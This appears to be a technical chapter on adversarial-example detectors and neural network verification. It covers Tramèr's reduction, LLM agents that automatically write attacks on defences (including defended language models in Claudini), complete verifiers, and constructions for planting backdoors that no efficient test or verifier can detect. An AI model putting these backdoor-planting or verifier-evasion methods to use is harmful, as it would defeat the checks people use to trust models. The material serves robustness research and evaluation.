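Some claims look doubtful before anyone runs an attack. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proves that anyone with a detector robust within distance $\epsilon$ can build a classifier robust within $\epsilon/2$. A detector is robust on a natural image $x$ if it accepts $x$ with the correct label and either correctly labels or rejects each image within $\epsilon$ of $x$.

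The new classifier first runs the detector on its input $\hat{x}$. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, the classifier returns the detector's label. Otherwise, it searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label. If there is none, it guesses.

Suppose an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to reach $\hat{x}$. The search will find at least one image, because $x$ is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts $x$. Any image the search finds is also within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$, so by the triangle inequality it is within $\epsilon$ of $x$. The detector correctly labels every image it accepts within $\epsilon$ of $x$. The classifier therefore labels every such $\hat{x}$ correctly.

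Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. A code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many by replacing the damaged message with the nearest valid one.

The classifier is useless in practice because nobody can efficiently search every image within $\epsilon/2$. But it needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data, rather than of computation, seems to limit robust classifiers. Adversarial training can reach 100% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10's training images and still do much worse on new ones. Nobody knew how to turn extra computation into robustness, so we should doubt a detector that implies a record-breaking classifier as much as we would doubt the classifier itself. This last step is a judgement rather than part of the theorem, and someone who thinks that a long search at test time could make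 classifiers much more robust has less reason to doubt the detector.

Tramèr applied the result to 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied a classifier better than the best one known. One CIFAR-10 detector's results implied a classifier with 75% accuracy under L2 changes of up to 1.45, while the best known classifier reached 30%. Another detector had good reported results on MNIST for L2 changes of up to 8.9. That is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different class, so an attacker could often replace the digit with one from another class.

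The same reasoning counts heavily against the claim that no counterexample exists. A ResNet-101 labels about 77% of natural ImageNet images correctly. If Yu and colleagues' detector wrongly rejects 20% of natural images, it still accepts at least 57% with the correct label. If no counterexamples existed within their L∞ budget of 0.1, the detector would be robust on all those images, and Tramèr's construction would yield a classifier with at least 57% accuracy under changes of up to 0.05. The best ImageNet classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 5% accuracy under changes of up to 0.05.

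Yu and colleagues' measured results imply far less. Tramèr's list includes their detector, with an implied accuracy of at least 7% against the same 5%. That makes it one of the 12, but a gap of two percentage points would raise little suspicion. Roth and colleagues' detector implied 66%, well below the best classifier's 79%, so it raised no suspicion. Attackers later got nearly every image past both detectors. The reduction can therefore flag an implausibly strong claim but miss a modest one that is false.

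The converse also holds. Given a classifier robust within $\epsilon/2$, one can build a detector for changes of up to $\epsilon$ by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled image within $\epsilon/2$. On an ordinary network, that detector would reject almost every natural image. It is useful only if the underlying classifier is already robust, so adding a detector doesn't remove the need for a robust classifier.

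### Automated attackers

Experts have traditionally designed adaptive attacks by hand, so whether a search fails depends partly on the expert's skill and patience. In 2021, Yao, Bielik and colleagues automated some of this work with a tool called A³, which searches for an effective combination of known attack components, such as loss functions and parameter settings. Agents based on language models can go further by reading a defence's code and writing a new attack for it.

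*AutoAdvExBench* tests such agents on image defences. The agent gets a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must produce adversarial versions of the images within a fixed budget. It breaks a defence if it reduces accuracy to less than half the original level. In the July 2025 version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that their strongest combination of agents broke 37% of defences in their original research code and 87% of defences rewritten by researchers as clear teaching exercises. The best single model they name, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% and 79% respectively. These models date from early and mid-2025 and have since been replaced by newer ones.

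The benchmark is still useful for understanding failures, because in their March 2025 preprint Carlini and colleagues broke the task into steps and recorded how far each agent got. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, their best agent on research code at the time, got 31 of 51 implementations to run properly, obtained usable gradients for 22, made a single-step attack work on 13 and broke 11. Of its 40 failures, 20 happened before it had a working version of the defence, and another 9 before it had a usable gradient. None of these 29 failures is evidence about whether adversarial images exist.

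No agent in the preprint broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that this version didn't have. Someone who saw only the success rates might have thought those defences were the most robust in the benchmark.

In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised attacks on defended language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. Those defences protect text systems, so the success rates don't carry over to image detectors. But researchers who test a new defence with only published attacks can no longer assume that attackers will use only those.

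Stronger automated attackers make a failed search more informative by raising $s$. In the worked example, if $s$ rises from 0.3 to 0.9, the probability that a counterexample exists despite a failed search falls from 41% to 9%. Stronger attackers also make old failures less informative, because a search that failed in 2019 used only the attacks available then. Repeating such a search is now cheap. In the 2025 preprint, the agents cost between \$0.51 and \$3.74 per defence, excluding the computer that ran the attacks.

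The value of $s$ still has to be measured, and the result depends on the test cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the teaching exercises but only 13% of the defences in research code. A tester who had measured $s$ on the exercises would have taken the agent's failures on research code as strong evidence of robustness, when they were weak evidence. An agent may also do better on a defence whose published attack was in its training data than on a new one. Carlini and colleagues doubted that this had inflated their results, because the agents hardly improved even when they were given the attack paper. More capable agents could presumably make better use of the paper.

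Failures by many agents are also not necessarily independent. In *Claudini*, most of the progress came from recombining known ideas, and the two best agents arrived separately at the same one. If agents have learned from the same papers and tend to try the same things, a defence that withstands one of them will often withstand the others for the same reason. But their failures differ to some extent. In the 2025 benchmark, the strongest combination of agents broke at least a tenth of the research-code defences that Claude Opus 4 had not broken by itself.

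For the disputed images, a failed search would be convincing if the agents had already found counterexamples on ordinary networks without access to the published line search, and then failed on a new classifier or detector after getting it to run and checking its gradients. Even if such a search had a 99% chance of finding a counterexample when one exists, someone who was 90% sure beforehand that one existed should still think so with a probability of about 8% after the search failed.

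## What would prove that no counterexample exists

A proof has to cover every image within the budget, including those that no attack has tried. Programs called complete verifiers can produce such proofs for ordinary adversarial examples on some networks. The noise test and the proximity test make the task much harder.

### The claim as a formal statement

Fix a classifier, a natural image $x$ with correct label $y$, and a budget. Let $B(x)$ be the set of all valid images within the budget, and let $c(x')$ be the label the classifier gives to $x'$. Yu and colleagues' noise test draws a single noise vector, so an image can pass by luck. To make the statement definite, let $\bar\Delta(x')$ be the average of $\Delta$ over all possible noise vectors. With thresholds $\tau$, $T_t$ and $T_u$, no counterexample exists for $x$ if

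$$\forall x' \in B(x):\quad c(x') = y \;\text{ or }\; \bar\Delta(x') > \tau \;\text{ or }\; K_t(x') > T_t \;\text{ or }\; K_u(x') > T_u$$

A proof must show that every image within the budget around a given original image either gets the correct label or fails at least one test. A proof for a whole dataset must show this for each original image in it, and the result doesn't extend to original images outside the dataset.

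There are too many possible altered images to check one by one. With a budget of 0.1, each value in an 8-bit image can take up to 51 levels, so a 224-by-224 colour image has up to $51^{150{,}528}$ altered versions, a number with about 257,000 digits.

A counterexample would have to violate all four conditions at once, so proving that none exists means showing that a set of constraints has no solution. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) states ordinary robustness in the same way, but with only two constraints: $x'$ lies within the budget, and some wrong class has a higher score than the correct one. If those two have no solution, neither does the full set. A proof of ordinary robustness therefore settles the disputed claim for that image, as the smoothing bound does for very small L2 budgets. The two tests matter only for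 images that have adversarial versions, but on ordinary networks almost all images do.

### What the two tests add

A verifier has to analyse one run of the network to check a label, while the noise test requires an average over a Gaussian in 150,528 dimensions. Sampling can estimate that average for one image, but a proof needs a bound that holds for every image in $B(x)$.

A tester could replace the average with 100 fixed noise vectors and require that none of them changes the label. The verifier would then have to analyse 101 copies of the network at once, one for the image and one for each noisy version, and the proof would cover only those 100 vectors.

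The proximity test is harder to verify because $K_u$ is the running time of an algorithm. The untargeted test takes up to 1,000 gradient steps, each starting from the result of the previous one. A verifier would have to follow the whole sequence for every possible starting image, and any looseness in its bounds after one step would carry over into the next. If the uncertainty doubled at each step, it would be about a million times larger after 20 steps.

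Using the true distance to the boundary would make the problem simpler. An image $x'$ is farther than $r$ from the boundary if every image $x''$ within $r$ of it has the same label. The claim then becomes a statement about all pairs $(x', x'')$, and needs only one more copy of the network. Verification software has started to support properties that apply a network several times. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the field's standard format could not describe such properties until a new version came out in 2026.

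A proof about true distance could also apply to the original proximity test on ImageNet, which an image can pass only if a differently labelled image lies within an L∞ distance of 0.03. It would be enough to show that no wrongly labelled, noise-robust image has such a neighbour. But this stronger statement is almost certainly false for an ordinary network, because a change of 0.03 is enough to switch the label of most natural images.

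### How a complete verifier works

A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample to it. Most complete verifiers exploit the structure of ReLU networks. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and outputs $\max(z, 0)$, so it is off when $z$ is negative and otherwise on, passing $z$ through unchanged. Once each neuron is fixed as on or off, the logits are a linear function of the image, and the worst case is easy to find.

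Suppose an attacker can change a single input by $\delta$, between −1 and 1, and that two neurons determine the correct class's lead over the wrong one:

$$m(\delta) = 0.6 + \max(\delta, 0) - \max(\delta + 0.5,\, 0)$$

The network is robust if $m$ is positive for every allowed $\delta$. The quickest check, interval arithmetic, bounds each neuron separately. The first neuron's output is at least 0 and the second's is at most 1.5, so $m$ is at least −0.9. Because this bound is negative, it doesn't prove the network robust. The bound is loose because the two extremes can't occur together. The second neuron reaches 1.5 only at $\delta = 1$, where the first outputs 1.

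Tjeng and colleagues instead describe each neuron with a variable $a$ that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. For the second neuron, with input $z = \delta + 0.5$ and output $o$, the constraints are

$$o \ge z, \quad o \ge 0, \quad o \le z + 0.5(1-a), \quad o \le 1.5a, \quad a \in \{0, 1\}$$

Setting $a = 0$ forces the output to 0, and setting $a = 1$ forces it to equal $z$. Linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers form a mixed-integer program, for which general-purpose solvers exist.

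Solvers typically use branch and bound. They first let $a$ take any value from 0 to 1, which makes the problem easy but allows outputs the real neuron can't produce. If the resulting bound is too weak, they split the problem into one case with $a = 0$ and another with $a = 1$, and bound each separately.

| Calculation | Lowest possible lead |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −0.9 |
| $a$ anywhere from 0 to 1 | −0.15 |
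| Second neuron off ($\delta \le -0.5$) | 0.6 |
| Second neuron on ($\delta \ge -0.5$) | 0.1 |

The lead is positive in both cases, so one split completes the proof, and the verifier doesn't need to split on the first neuron.

With $n$ neurons that could be on or off, there are up to $2^n$ cases to check. But many neurons never change state within the budget, so they don't need to be split into cases. The number that might change state affects verification time more than the size of the network does. Tjeng and colleagues verified two MNIST networks, each with 4,804 neurons but trained differently. One had an average of 121 neurons that might change state and took 3.5 seconds per image. The other, which was adversarially trained, had 546 and took 136 seconds.

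The noise test would multiply this number. If each copy of the second network had about 546 such neurons, 101 copies would have more than 55,000.

### Worst cases and current scale

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but no known algorithm can quickly find one, or rule one out, in every case. One of the competition's benchmarks shows why by turning 3-SAT problems, a famously hard type of logic puzzle, into ReLU networks. Half of each network computes whether the inputs solve the puzzle, and the other half checks that every input is exactly 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

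In the worst case, the disputed claim is at least as hard to prove as ordinary robustness, because the two are the same when the thresholds are so loose that every image passes both tests. A proposed counterexample is still easy to check if the tests use fixed noise vectors and the true distance to the decision boundary, but checking it may be hard if they use an exact average over all noise.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and verifiers have improved greatly on typical cases. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) reports that Reluplex, the verifier by Katz and colleagues, could take a few hours to check one input of a network with 300 hidden neurons. Tjeng and colleagues soon handled a network with more than 100,000 hidden neurons.

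In the 2026 competition, the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, solved 80% of problems on CIFAR-100 networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, within 100 seconds each. Its developers, who also designed this benchmark, had already removed the images that a simple method could verify. α,β-CROWN also solved all 18 problems for VGG-16, an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters, although some of these allowed changes to only one pixel. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding agent, came second.

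Most of these budgets are far smaller than the 0.1, or about 25/255, that Yu and colleagues used in their detector's main experiments. The competition's hardest robustness problems come from networks trained to be easy to verify, with L∞ budgets of 1/255 to 8/255.

For one of these CIFAR-10 networks, α,β-CROWN proved that 35% of the test images have no adversarial image within 8/255, so they have no counterexample either. The network misclassifies another 43%, and about 1% of the verification attempts timed out. The network labels the remaining images, roughly 20%, correctly, but they do have adversarial images. A proof would have to take the two tests into account only for these images.

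### How far attacks fall short of exact answers

Where verification is feasible, it also shows how much closer adversarial images can be than the ones attacks find. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, compared the distances found by the CW attack with the minimum distances on an MNIST network with three layers of 24 neurons. They tried to get each of ten images classified as each of the nine other digits, for 90 tasks in total. Starting from the distance CW had found, they repeatedly used Reluplex to check whether a closer adversarial image existed, until the range of possible minimum distances was at most 0.001 wide.

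Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 tasks for L∞ distance on the ordinary network. On these, the average distance fell from 0.042 to 0.038, and the average improvement per task was 12%. In many cases the true minimum was 30% to 40% lower than the attack's result. Gradient descent had settled in a local minimum, and starting from random nearby points hardly helped. The gaps on the unfinished tasks may have been larger or smaller.

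The same method can test a defence against all possible attacks. On the 35 tasks that Reluplex finished for both an ordinary and an adversarially trained network, adversarial training raised the average minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, but it reduced the distance in seven of them.

Tjeng and colleagues' results give a direct measurement of an attack's power, the probability $s$ that it finds an adversarial image when one exists. The table covers four MNIST networks with the same architecture, each trained for a different budget. The last column excludes images the network misclassifies without an attack.

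| L∞ budget | Errors without attack | Errors under PGD | Exact worst case | Share of existing adversarial images PGD found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 89% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 82% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 79% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 57% |

Someone who thought an adversarial image was 50% likely to exist should lower that estimate to 10% if PGD fails at a budget of 0.1, but only to 30% if it fails at 0.4. PGD was much more likely to miss when the nearest adversarial image lay close to the edge of the budget. These figures are for ordinary adversarial images, and an attack that also has to pass two tests will probably miss more often.

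The gap can be far larger than either study found. A ReLU network divides image space into regions in which it is linear, and finding the nearest adversarial image within one region is a tractable optimisation problem. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) use this in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*. Solving the problem for every region would give the exact minimum distance, but there are far too many regions, so they search several hundred near the best image found so far.

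They attacked an MNIST network that had been adversarially trained against L∞ changes, using L2 changes of up to 2.0. PGD with 10,000 random restarts reduced the network's accuracy to 53.6%, DeepFool to 91.8%, and their own attack to 3.2%. On an ordinary MNIST network with the same L2 limit, every attack except single-start PGD reduced accuracy to less than 3%.

Several of the boundary distances in earlier sections also rely on DeepFool, so the values for adversarially trained networks may be much too large. Likewise, an adversarial image that seems far from the boundary may be close to a part of it that the attack missed.

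Incomplete verifiers quickly compute lower bounds on the distance by analyzing a simplified version of the network, but they underestimate the distance, whereas attacks overestimate it. On small MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best such bound was less than half the true minimum L∞ distance. For a network that isn't trained with verification in mind, the true distance can therefore lie anywhere in a wide gap between the lower bound from fast verifiers and the smallest distance found by attacks.

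### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

If full verification is too slow, testing cannot always take its place, because some networks have weaknesses that no efficient test can reveal. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, where a malicious trainer delivers a classifier and keeps a secret key. The trainer can use the key to change any input slightly so that the classifier gives a different answer, but no efficient algorithm without the key can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one.

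Their first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which are easy to check but infeasible to forge without the secret key. The altered classifier checks the input for a valid signature, which could be hidden in the least significant digits, and changes its answer if it finds one. A tester who can only run the classifier cannot feasibly find an input on which it differs from the original, because that would require forging a signature. The check might be noticed, however, by someone who can read the code.

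The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to specific training methods in which the first layer's weights are random and stay fixed, including one for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. The trainer follows the prescribed method but draws the random weights from a slightly different distribution. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

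If a training method that produces perfectly robust classifiers had a backdoor of this second kind, some classifier would have an adversarial example for every input, yet no efficient test could distinguish it from a robust one. Passing such tests would then be no evidence of robustness if the trainer might be malicious.

This also limits fast verifiers. A verifier that makes no false claims can never certify an image on the backdoored network. If it often certified images on the robust one, we could use its answers to tell the two networks apart, which is supposed to be impossible. So it must almost always fail to certify images on the robust network too. If a fast verifier regularly certifies the networks that a training method produces, that method can't have an undetectable backdoor of this kind within the certified budget.

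The result rules out a guarantee that efficient testing will work on every network, whatever its origin. It implies much less about networks that nobody has tampered with. It doesn't show that ordinary training creates weaknesses that are hard to find, and adversarial images are easy to find on ordinary networks. It also doesn't make a failed search on an untampered network worthless.

The result is also about adversarial examples in general, not specifically images that pass both tests. Random noise would scramble a signature hidden in the least significant digits, so images carrying one would probably fail the noise test. Goldwasser and colleagues propose adding noise to neutralise backdoors, but they warn that a trainer who knows what noise to expect can design the backdoor to survive it.

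### Proofs about networks as they actually run

Even a correct proof may not apply to the network in use. Verifiers usually use exact real arithmetic, but computers round after each operation. In the common 64-bit format, computing $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ from left to right gives 0, because the format can't represent $2^{53} + 1$, while $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. The order of additions can depend on the hardware, the software library and how many images the computer processes at once.

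Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, turned such differences into backdoors. They gave an MNIST network extra neurons that detect the number format or the order of additions and change the network's answers. One version had 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. They tested eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations. All missed the backdoor triggered by the number format and the hardest of the three triggered by the order of additions. However, none of the computing environments they tried set off that hardest order-based backdoor.

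These networks were built to deceive, whereas in an ordinary network rounding errors are usually tiny compared with the distances at issue here, so they should rarely change the label of an image 0.3 from the boundary. The proximity test may be more sensitive to them, because a small error early in a long series of gradient steps can grow and change the final count.

Verifiers also make mistakes. One of the competition's benchmarks contains counterexamples hidden so that PGD is unlikely to find them. On that benchmark, α,β-CROWN gave one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, and another leading verifier, NeuralSAT, gave eight. On a benchmark of vision transformers, a verifier called ACT reported proving all 200 properties, while the next best reported 123. The benchmark's designers had removed the images for which PGD found adversarial examples, so a verifier that always answered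 "robust" would be hard to catch. ACT's results may be right, but we can't confirm them from the score alone.

The organisers' long-term goal is for verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check. Checking these proofs would catch errors in the verifier, but not differences between the idealised network and the real one. To account for those differences, Szász and colleagues expect verifiers to need strong assumptions about the computer that runs the network. For example, if the computer always performs the same operations in the same order, the verifier can follow that order and apply the same rounding rules.
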